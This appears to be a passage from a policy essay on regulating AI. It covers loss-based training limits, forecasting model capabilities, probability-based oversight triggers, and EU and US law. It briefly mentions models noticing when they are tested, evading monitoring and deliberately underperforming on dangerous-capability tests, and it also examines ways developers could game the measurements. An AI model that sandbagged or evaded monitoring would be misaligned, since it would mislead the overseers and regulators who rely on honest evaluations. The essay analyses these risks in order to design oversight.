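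Human forecasters haven't clearly done better. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave an average probability of 8.6% to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong track records gave 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One unexpected result doesn't discredit either group, but a regulator relying on their forecasts would have been unprepared for it.

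### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

A model's scores would be much easier to forecast if one number, available before the later stages of training, determined what the model could do. Pretraining loss is the leading candidate, and OpenAI and Anthropic had a public exchange about it in late 2026.

OpenAI reports pretraining loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it assigns the correct token a probability of 25%, the loss for that token is −ln(0.25), or 1.39. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over all the tokens.

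*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. This small improvement in prediction accompanied an enormous improvement in ability.

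*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using this number as a shared measure for safety standards. It appeared on 22 November and included loss figures from OpenAI, a kind of data that companies had rarely published. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better compression, while the many other training methods mostly make use of what compression has produced.

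*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would typically give the correct token a probability of about 50%. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be and says today's tests may not cover them. He also expects models to notice more often that they are being tested, and current methods of checking their behaviour to become less reliable.

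He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack the safety arguments for them, before anyone uses the models. He also wants common limits, based on loss "and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning. The industry would then set the next limit.

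Like an uncertainty trigger, the proposed limit on loss would apply because nobody can predict what a model beyond it would do. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how uncertain people are about the model. Setting the limit would still require a guess about where surprises begin.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses in the proposal, all of which Pachocki himself acknowledged. Losses are hard to compare between companies, aren't tied to tests that anyone can act on, and leave out progress made after pre-training. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either.

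Models' losses are hard to compare partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. If a model gives a word a 25% probability as one token, the loss on that token is 1.39. If another model splits the same word into two tokens and gives the whole word the same probability, the total loss is also 1.39, but the average per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would not be hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the effect.

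### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using it as the basis for a limit, because later training can change the model so much. His main evidence combined OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, as Faisal reports:

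| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a rule that stopped models below a loss between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. o1 and o3 also differ on Epoch AI's public index, where they score 142.7 and 147.1, so the difference between them doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests.

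According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would be very easy to evade, because a developer could change its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as strong. He also worries that a company that complied honestly, and so couldn't improve pretraining, would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

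Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: overall ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because nobody else can check figures for unreleased models. Tracking these three things would cover more of the danger, but they are harder to measure than loss, as the saturated tests and disputed estimates of research speed show.

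### The AI Futures Project's objections

Larsen and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They support the proposal but think other ways of slowing AI down would work better.

A developer could game a capability estimate that is based on a model's loss. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and they would find it hard to decide whether some changes counted as gaming. A developer might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or use data that made the loss worse in a way that was difficult to reverse. Auditors would need to read the training code and examine the data, and might have to train the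 model further to see whether its ability came back.

Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but concedes that deliberately sabotaging it on a known set of text would be trivial. Although the measure seems hard to distort by accident, an auditor would have to choose the text and inspect the training to guard against deliberate manipulation.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that if companies kept discovering better training methods but couldn't use them, the discoveries would accumulate. A thief could take them, or a company that left the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. They also find it plausible that later training could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build better models despite the limit.

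They would still accept the limit if a reasonable third party ruled on disputes. A delay has value even if progress later catches up, and companies could amend an imperfect standard once it was in place. But these are arguments about slowing AI down. A rule meant to detect poorly understood models has to meet a stricter requirement, because it needs loss to predict ability.

### What loss can predict

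A forecaster who knew only that a model had a loss of 0.90 would have needed a range of Epoch scores at least 22 points wide to cover GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch's best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so 22 points is about 19 months of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's losses hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models improved greatly.

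Loss seems to predict capabilities better when models have had similar later training. OpenAI had not applied its reasoning methods to either GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but a larger comparison gives a similar result.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the losses of their pretrained versions on the same text, adjusted them for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts each finished model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The results were similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which partly answers a worry that OpenAI's figures reflect a growing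 focus on code.

At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models were improving about twice as fast, by 13.3 points a year. If closed models behaved the same way, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that closed models do, especially if a limit made companies concentrate on later training.

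His result is encouraging for forecasting, but a major limitation is that he judged the formula on the same 19 models he fitted it to. Formulas usually do worse on new cases. The formula also uses release date as a proxy for what companies had learned about later training by then, so a sudden advance in reinforcement learning would make its predictions wrong without changing the loss.

Forecasters can be wrong about loss itself. At the rate Cotra, Denain and a colleague measured before the speed-up of February 2026, loss would have taken more than six years to fall from 0.90 to 0.76. At the new rate, it takes less than one. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 succeeded, but it used small versions of the same model, while an outsider has to extrapolate from models built in different ways. Expectations about pretraining have also been poor. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*,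 reported growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", about a year before progress sped up.

A perfect forecast of a model's loss would still not show which skills the model will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is hard to prove because some companies may have made private forecasts, but no published forecast contradicts it. Pachocki also admits that he does not know which abilities will appear over the next range of losses. A regulator should therefore ask developers to forecast a model's scores on specific tests after all training, and let them use loss as one piece of evidence.

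### Forecasting after the answer is known

A developer can make its forecasts look excellent by testing the model privately first. If it has already seen a score of 72%, it can "predict" 70% to 74% and get an interval score of 4. That forecast is not evidence of how well the developer can predict abilities it hasn't measured.

Narrow 90% ranges that never miss suggest that the forecaster already knew the answers. Well-calibrated 90% ranges should miss one time in ten, so the chance that 50 independent ones all hold is about 0.5%. A cautious forecaster could also have a perfect record by giving very wide ranges, but would have a poor interval score.

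Developers test saved copies of a model throughout training, so a forecast deadline just before the official tests would come far too late. A better deadline is after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, since Kaplan's figures show how much the later training can add. If a developer keeps retraining a released model, each substantial update would need its own deadline.

A forecaster can avoid an oversight duty without secret testing by including easy tests. Suppose a poor forecaster's ranges contain the result on only 70% of difficult tests. The forecaster predicts results for five difficult tests and for 15 tests on which every recent model scores nearly 100%, giving ranges for the easy tests that are certain to hold. A rule that imposes the duty at five misses in 20 then applies only if all five difficult forecasts fail. If the forecasts are independent, the chance of this is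 0.2%, whereas 20 difficult forecasts would trigger the duty about 76% of the time.

The developer can also adjust the result to match the forecast. If a test score varies from run to run and each run has a 40% chance of landing in the forecast range, at least one of three runs will land there 78% of the time, and the developer can report that run. The developer can instead stop improving the prompt once the score enters the range. A low forecast followed by a weak test is the worst combination, because the forecast's apparent success makes the low score look more trustworthy. An outside evaluator should run the tests, with a fixed number of attempts and the same protections against weak elicitation that an elicitation-gap test needs.

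### Sealed forecasts on someone else's tests

A regulator could prevent much of this by choosing which tests the developer must predict. It might keep a pool of several hundred tests in different fields, remove those that recent models have saturated, and draw 20 at random for each new model. The developer would receive a description of each test, a few sample tasks and the scores of earlier models, then submit its predicted score ranges before the deadline. Some of the tests should be new or private, so the developer can't have already run them on saved copies of the model.

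If the developer doesn't want competitors to learn what it expects from an unreleased model, it can keep the forecasts secret until after the tests by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. This is a short code that anyone can calculate from the file but that doesn't reveal its contents. After the tests, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can confirm that the code matches. The file should include some random text, because otherwise a competitor could try likely forecasts until one produced the same code. The regulator should accept only one fingerprint for each model, or a developer could register a hundred forecasts and reveal only the most accurate.

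An outside forecaster should register predicted ranges for the same tests as the developer, using only public information. If both forecast badly, the results surprised insiders and outsiders alike. If only the developer forecasts well, it knows something others don't, and a regulator could ask it to explain its forecasts before deciding whether to lift any duty. The comparison also helps check for secret testing, since a developer whose forecasts suddenly become far more accurate than everyone else's should be able to say why.

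When a model is tested for dangerous skills, a score above the predicted range means that the developer underestimated the model. A score below the range may mean that the model is less capable than expected, that the test was weak or that the model deliberately underperformed, so the regulator should investigate it but count it separately from scores above the range.

Tests can't reveal forecasting errors about abilities that nobody thought to test. To cover part of that gap, the regulator could also ask each forecaster for the probability that, within a year of release, someone will demonstrate a dangerous ability that none of the tests measured. It would take years to learn whether these probabilities were accurate, but a developer that answered 20% would have told the regulator directly how uncertain it was about the model's untested abilities.

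## Turning a measurement into a duty

Lawmakers can tie the duty to the probability that a model has passed a capability threshold. That probability usually rises with uncertainty, but it stays tiny for a model far below the threshold. A duty triggered by uncertainty alone would apply to every hobbyist with an untested small model.

### The probability of having passed the threshold

Suppose evaluators place models on a scale where 70 marks a dangerous level of ability, and a duty begins when there is more than a 5% probability that a model's true ability is above 70. The evaluators describe what they know about each model with a best estimate and a standard deviation, which is the typical size of their error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability depends only on how many standard deviations separate the estimate from the threshold:

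distance = (threshold − estimate) ÷ standard deviation

| Model | Estimate | Standard deviation | Distance | Probability of exceeding 70 | Duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, well tested | 60 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.04% | No |
| Middling, poorly tested | 50 | 15 | 1.3 | 9% | Yes |
| Hobbyist's | 10 | 15 | 4.0 | 0.003% | No |

The duty applies to the middling model even though the strong one is probably ten points more capable. Evaluators know as little about the hobbyist's model as about the middling one, but even a very large error would still leave the hobbyist's model far below 70.

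Nobody has tested the hobbyist's model, so its estimate of 10 has to come from what people know about other models of its size. Statisticians call this starting belief a prior. The upper confidence bound doesn't need one, and with enough test results the two methods nearly agree. After 30 failures in 30 attempts, an evaluator who started by treating every success rate as equally likely would put the probability that the true rate exceeds 10% at 3.8%. The corresponding figure in the confidence-bound calculation is 4.2%. The prior matters much more when there are few results, and the trigger is meant for those cases. A regulator should therefore publish the prior for each class of model instead of letting the developer choose it.

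The same calculation covers models known to be dangerous. An estimate of 80 with a standard deviation of 3 gives a probability above 99.9%. A single number can therefore serve as both a capability threshold and an uncertainty trigger. The duties should still differ, because more testing would add little when the answer is already clear.

### Why the tail deserves distrust

A 5% limit depends on the outer edge of the curve, where evaluators have the least evidence. The calculation assumes that the estimate isn't systematically too high or too low, that the standard deviation is right, and that errors follow a bell curve. The last assumption is doubtful because errors around at least one capability trend failed most statistical tests for a bell curve.

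Replacing the bell curve with a curve that makes extreme errors more likely can show how much the choice of curve matters. The table uses a common choice, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviations.

| Model | Bell curve | Heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, well tested | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| Middling, poorly tested | 9% | 5.2% |
| Hobbyist's | 0.003% | 0.3% |

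Switching curves doesn't change the decisions at a 5% limit, though the middling model only just remains under the duty. The two small probabilities change by a factor of 12 for the strong model and nearly 100 for the hobbyist's. If the limit were 0.1%, switching curves would put all three models under the duty. A limit of several percent is therefore much more dependable than one of a tenth of a percent. This is a problem because the worst dangers seem to call for very low limits.

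A biased estimate can distort the probability more than the wrong curve does. If weak elicitation has left the strong model's estimate 6 points too low, the correct estimate is 66 and the probability is 9%, the same as for the middling model. The narrow standard deviation does not reflect this bias.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of such a bias. They assume that evaluators report the highest level of danger any test has detected, which is a lower bound, so the estimate can only err downwards. If the tests are equally sensitive along the whole scale, with sensitivity k, the chance of noticing that a model has passed a threshold is:

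chance of detection = 1 − e^(−k × points past the threshold)

With k at 0.1, for example, evaluators would notice a model 10 points past the threshold 63% of the time, and would reach 95% only when the model was 30 points past it. Their estimates would be about 10 points too low on average. With k at 0.3, they would notice a model 10 points past the threshold 95% of the time, and their estimates would be about 3 points too low on average.

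Those sensitivities are invented, and Bova and colleagues concede that real ones are hard to measure. They also simplify strongly by putting every danger on a single scale. But a regulator can still learn from their work not to centre the bell curve on the highest level anyone has detected. They recommend dividing the testing budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that evaluators keep up with ordinary progress and can't fall too far behind if a model's capabilities jump.

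### Five alarms or one calculation

The upper bound, the benchmark residual, the elicitation gap, evaluator disagreement and prediction error could each trigger a duty on their own. Suppose each one wrongly flags 5% of well-understood models and correctly flags 60% of poorly understood ones, with independent errors.

| Measures needed to trigger the duty | Well-understood models flagged | Poorly understood models flagged |
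|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 23% | 99% |
| At least two | 2.3% | 91% |
| At least three | 0.1% | 68% |
| All five | Almost none | 8% |

When any one measure can trigger the duty, false alarms grow with the number of measures. If each measure wrongly flags 5% of well-understood models, three together flag 14% and ten flag 40%. A regulator with five measures could bring the total back to about 5% by setting the false-alarm rate of each at 1%, but each would then miss more of the models it should flag.

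Requiring two measures to agree looks best in the table, but the table unrealistically assumes that the measures are independent. On a saturated test, forecasters correctly predict a score near 100% and all evaluators record one. The missing upper bound is then the only sign that nobody knows the limit of the model's ability, so a rule that needed two alarms would not trigger a duty.

A weighted index has a similar weakness, because good results on some measures can offset a terrible one. An index might give equal weight to five measures, each scored from 0 to 100 with 100 the worst, and impose the duty at an average of 50. A model with the worst possible elicitation gap and 20 on everything else would average 36, so the duty would not apply. The weights would also be hard to defend in court, since there is no natural way to decide how large a forecasting error is equivalent to a given elicitation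 gap.

The measures work better as inputs to the probability. An elicitation gap raises the estimate, while evaluator disagreement and past forecasting errors widen the standard deviation. If a developer reports an estimate of 55 with a standard deviation of 4, which reflects only the limited number of tasks, the probability of exceeding 70 is below 0.01%. An outside team then finds a 5-point elicitation gap, which raises the estimate to 60. Disagreement among evaluators, after allowing for chance, adds a standard deviation of 6 points. Combining the two as independent errors gives a standard deviation of √(4² + 6²), or about 7.2. The probability rises to 8%, which triggers the duty.

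This calculation partly counts the same problem twice if evaluators disagree because some elicit a model's capabilities better than others. A jump above the trend is also hard to convert into points. A regulator might widen the standard deviation for a model with a large unexplained residual, but there is little evidence on how much to widen it. Still, everyone could see and dispute each adjustment, which is harder with a score built from arbitrary weights.

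### Size first, uncertainty second

Measuring all this takes months of skilled work, so choosing which models to measure requires a rule that takes less work to apply. A two-stage design selects models by size, then sets the duties for each one according to the uncertainty about what it can do.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of which have passed the threshold for being dangerous, and the measurement catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Measuring every model would catch 9 dangerous models and wrongly flag about 50 harmless ones. If a size filter first narrowed the field to 40 models, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones, the measurement would catch about 8 and wrongly flag about 2. Adding the filter would miss about one more dangerous model but avoid 960 tests and about 48 false alarms.

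The filter's wording matters as much as its numerical threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares two versions of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations or if its developer used enough computing to expect performance similar to that of a 2024 model trained with that many. The final version covered a model only if it passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The "or" was meant to include capable models that used little computing, while the "and" was meant to leave out cheap ones. For a first stage that leads only to measurement, the "or" is better, because the second stage can release a model that was wrongly included but never examines one that was wrongly left out.

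Lawmakers could also use the size of the company as the filter. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a rule covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Such a rule would surely cover Anthropic, even though, as Kaplan disclosed in December, it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. A company's spending also changes more slowly than training methods do, so lawmakers would have to update the rule less often.

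Much of their broader case counts against any trigger based on a model's properties. Some dangers come from the company, such as poorly guarded research secrets or an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Others come from combinations of models. A company might have a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together. A probability calculated for each model separately would leave out this danger. They also argue that it is unwise to base the law's coverage on dangerous properties while scientists still dispute how to measure them. They think regulation's main task for now may be to reduce that uncertainty.

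The objection is persuasive about which companies to cover but less persuasive about what should happen afterwards, because a regulator that covers ten large companies still has to decide which of their models should get scarce testers and strict safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for requirements based on a model's properties inside a regime that covers companies. They warn that a trigger based on dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for them. An uncertainty trigger reduces that problem when a developer's failure to look keeps the standard deviation large and the duty in force. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test could also miss a small firm that trains a dangerous model cheaply by distilling a stronger one, so a regulator would need a separate power to cover such a model by name.

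### Matching duties to probabilities

Oversight duties can reduce uncertainty about a model through more testing, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. They can also limit the harm that might occur in the meantime through staged release and stronger safeguards. The EU's voluntary code of practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes measures of both kinds. Developers that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. The options for staged release include admitting only vetted users at first, widening access as monitoring results come in, and initially withholding the model's weights from public download.

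Economists decide whether a test is worth its cost by calculating its value of information, which is how much the result is expected to improve a decision. In a hypothetical case, safeguards for a model cost $20 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them causes $500 million of harm on average. If the safeguards fully prevent that harm, they are worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 20 ÷ 500, or 4%.

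| Probability that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Expected cost | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | No safeguards | $0.2 million | Almost nothing | $0.2 million |
| 9% | Safeguards | $20 million | $1.8 million | $18.2 million |
| 95% | Safeguards | $20 million | $19 million | $1 million |

Testing is most valuable when the probability that a model is dangerous is intermediate, because the result could change the decision. Even a perfect test of the strong, well-tested model would be worth only $200,000. If a model is almost certainly dangerous, the money is better spent on safeguards.

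A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones is worth $7.7 million when the probability of danger is 9%, compared with $18.2 million for a test that makes no mistakes. At a 40% probability it is worth nothing, because a clean result would still leave a 13% chance of danger and the developer would keep the safeguards on. A regulator that ordered this test for such a model would waste the developer's money, and should ask for a better test or none.

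By the same calculation, a limit like 5% makes sense when a safeguard's burden is a twentieth of the harm it would prevent. Light duties, such as reporting incidents, should therefore begin at a lower probability than heavy ones, such as delaying a release. The limit should be lower for publishing a model's weights than for opening a paid service, because nobody can recall the weights if the estimate is wrong.

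For the worst cases, the limit falls in the tail of the distribution. If the harm were a thousand times the cost of the safeguard, the limit would be 0.1%, and estimates of a probability that small depend mostly on which curve the evaluator chose. Those estimates don't deserve much trust, so lawmakers would do better to require the safeguard for every model that passes the size filter.

### When a duty ends

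A duty that begins at 5% should end at a somewhat lower figure, such as 3%. Otherwise, a model near the limit could move in and out of the duty with every new test. The developer should also be able to work out beforehand roughly what it would take to reach the lower figure. For the middling model, with an estimate of 50, the standard deviation would have to fall from 15 to about 10.6. If the estimate stays at 50 and all the uncertainty comes from having too few tasks, that would take about twice as many independent tasks.

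The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as presenting systemic risk, and it includes a procedure for ending that designation. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, must give "objective, detailed and new reasons", and can ask again six months after a refusal. Requiring new reasons prevents endless appeals over the same evidence. But six months is a large part of a leading model's commercial life, and the Commission "may decide to reassess", so it can decline. An uncertainty trigger could give developers a firmer right if the law published an exit probability and required the regulator to lift the duty once the evidence brought the estimate below it.

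Critics of precaution have good reason to worry about duties that never end. Nobody can prove that a model lacks every dangerous ability, and an answer to one question often raises another. Officials also have an incentive to be too cautious, since people will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom notice a useful product they delayed. A numerical limit helps because the developer has to get below 3%, not down to zero. It doesn't help if the remaining uncertainty comes from the gap between the tests and the real danger, which more tasks of the same kind won't close.

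For those cases the restrictions could expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless the regulator gives written reasons for renewing them and names the evidence that would end them. If it can't name any, it should have to fall back on monitoring. The drawback is that restrictions on a poorly understood model might lapse because the regulator didn't know what to ask for. But the alternative is a permanent restriction that no developer could satisfy, and monitoring would at least continue to produce evidence.

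### What European law already allows

The EU's rules on general-purpose models partly follow the two-stage design. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model presents systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities above 10^25 operations.

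A developer whose model is above that threshold can argue that the model is an exception, but Article 52 requires the Commission to reject the argument if the developer can't substantiate it. Missing evidence therefore already counts against the developer, as it would under an uncertainty trigger. However, the presumption is based on computing power, and nobody measures how much remains unknown about what the model can do.

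The Commission applies the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when it designates a smaller model. They include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the training data, the computing used, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a high market impact once a model has reached 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. None of the seven criteria covers how well anyone understands the model.

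The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers in the Act. Whether it could add a measure of uncertainty is debatable. The Act's explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, requires thresholds and benchmarks to be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. The width of a confidence interval predicts neither very well. The probability that a model has passed a threshold fits the requirement better, but a model with a 9% probability most likely lacks the capability. A developer could argue that the Act covers only models that have it, so amending the Act would be safer than using a delegated act.

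The Act allows an inquiry to begin on suspicion. The European Commission's *Article 90* page explains that a scientific panel can alert the EU's AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The alert allows the Commission to use its powers to assess the matter, so it works like a duty to find out more, triggered by a vote rather than a numerical threshold.

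The European Commission's code of practice deals with uncertainty most directly. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for the elicitation gap ("under-elicitation of model evaluations") and prediction error ("historical accuracy of similar assessments"). They must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, which gives a regulator forecasts to check later. Finally, they must report the margins they used and the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold.

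The code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. The 5% rule would do so. For a bell curve, this means a margin of 1.645 standard deviations between the estimate and the threshold, or about 5 points for the strong, well-tested model and 25 for the middling one. Regulators could therefore introduce the rule as guidance on an existing commitment. It would bind only developers that had signed the code, but regulators could see whether the calculation works before anyone wrote it into law.

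### Knowing in advance

A developer can find out before training whether its model will pass a compute threshold, because training a large model takes considerable planning, including setting aside computing power at the start (the Act's text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*). But no developer can know that early which capabilities its tests will fail to rule out. This matters because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, when a law's scope is unclear, some companies spend money complying with rules that don't apply to them, and others break rules without realising it.

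The two-stage design removes part of the problem, because the developer knows from the start that evaluators will measure its model and which duties might follow. The regulator could remove more of it by publishing the prior, the tests and the formula, so that developers can estimate from early versions of a model which duties they will face. If a later test raises the probability, the new duties should apply only from that date, so that a developer that followed the rules after a 2% result is not found to have released its model illegally.

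### How much Congress could leave to a regulator

A statute can't list every test, so Congress would have to let an agency fill in the details. The Institute for Law & AI paper describes how American courts have made this harder. Until 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best.

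The paper illustrates the change with electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to regulate "small electric motors", and the department decided in 2010 that this included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. They lost because the court deferred to the department, but they would have a better chance today. An agency interpreting a phrase like "insufficiently understood model" would face the same kind of lawsuit, with much more money at stake.

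Congress can largely avoid this by expressly authorising the agency to define the term and update the definition. Two other doctrines limit how vague the authorisation can be. The nondelegation doctrine requires a statute to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts apply it leniently, and the Supreme Court has used it to strike down laws only twice, both times in 1935, though some commentators expect a stricter test. The major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in 2022, requires an agency to have clear permission to decide matters of great economic or political significance.

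The paper describes a hypothetical agency that has long defined advanced models by computing power and then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of AI. A court might find that Congress never clearly approved the change. An agency that moved from computing power to a probability would face at least as great a risk of that ruling. Congress should therefore specify in the statute the dangers it covers, the duties it imposes, and the probability at which each duty begins and ends. The agency could then choose the tests, the prior and the shape of the curve.

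A test written into a regulation can also become outdated before the agency can replace it. Changing a federal regulation normally takes several months to several years, and White House review can add several more months. METR's enlarged task suite was nearly saturated about a month after it appeared. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers above a set speed. Ordinary computers improved so fast that the government had to raise the limit repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became useless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that lawmakers provide for replacing a metric as well as updating its value. Congress could fix the probability that triggers an oversight duty and let the agency approve new tests through a shorter procedure.

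### Has anyone proposed a number?

No law or published proposal appears to set a numerical level of uncertainty about a model's capabilities at which a duty begins. The best-known proposals use other triggers, but new ones are published so often that a lesser-known one may set such a level.

The American bills rely mainly on size or on judgements about danger. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, sets requirements that vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December there were a revised version and two competing bills, all surveyed in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would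 let the government block dangerous models, but none is known to specify how sure the regulator must be that a model is dangerous or safe.

The Institute for Law & AI's paper comes closest in principle to an uncertainty trigger. It suggests that a legal definition could include an "epistemic element" to separate well-understood models from those that may pose unfamiliar risks. Models would leave the category as regulators became familiar with them. The paper cites the American law on new chemicals as a precedent. It gives no number, however, and says the idea might be difficult to put into practice. According to the paper, lawmakers would probably need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or a regulator that sorts models by a set procedure. One possible proxy is the probability that a model has passed a threshold.

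Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose a numerical limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government could require it to stay below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. That is a generous allowance, since it compounds to about 11% a year. An honest assessor who knew little about a model would probably report a higher risk, so ignorance could trigger restrictions indirectly. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best of their four options if done well, but admit that such assessments are subjective and a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. Estimating whether a model has passed a capability threshold is a narrower task, because it leaves out who might misuse the model and how much damage they would do. Evaluators can also check some capability estimates against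 later tests, but nobody can check a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe by waiting to see what happens.

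## Who checks the measurements, and what developers gain by distorting them

If a number determines whether a developer must pay for $20 million of safeguards, the developer has a reason to influence that number. Each of the five measures has its own weak points, but all of them depend on tests, and the easiest way to influence the result is to skip the tests. How much the developer gains by skipping them depends on what the law assumes about an untested model.

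### Two defaults for an untested model

Under a lenient default, a duty begins only after tests have revealed too much uncertainty. Under a strict default, an untested model counts as maximally uncertain, so the duty applies from the start and ends only if testing reduces the uncertainty enough. Suppose thorough testing costs $3 million, the duty costs $20 million, and the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that testing would lift the duty. Testing then costs $3 million plus a 30% chance of paying $20 million, or $9 million on average.

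| Developer's choice | Expected cost, lenient default | Expected cost, strict default |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | Nothing | $20 million |
| Thorough tests | $9 million | $9 million |
| Cheaper choice | No tests | Thorough tests |

Under the lenient default, a developer saves $9 million by not testing. One that has already tested the model for its own purposes can avoid the cost of the duty by withholding a worrying result. Under the strict default, testing costs $11 million less than not testing. A developer that expects to fail the tests may still skip them and accept the duty, but the safeguards are then in place anyway.

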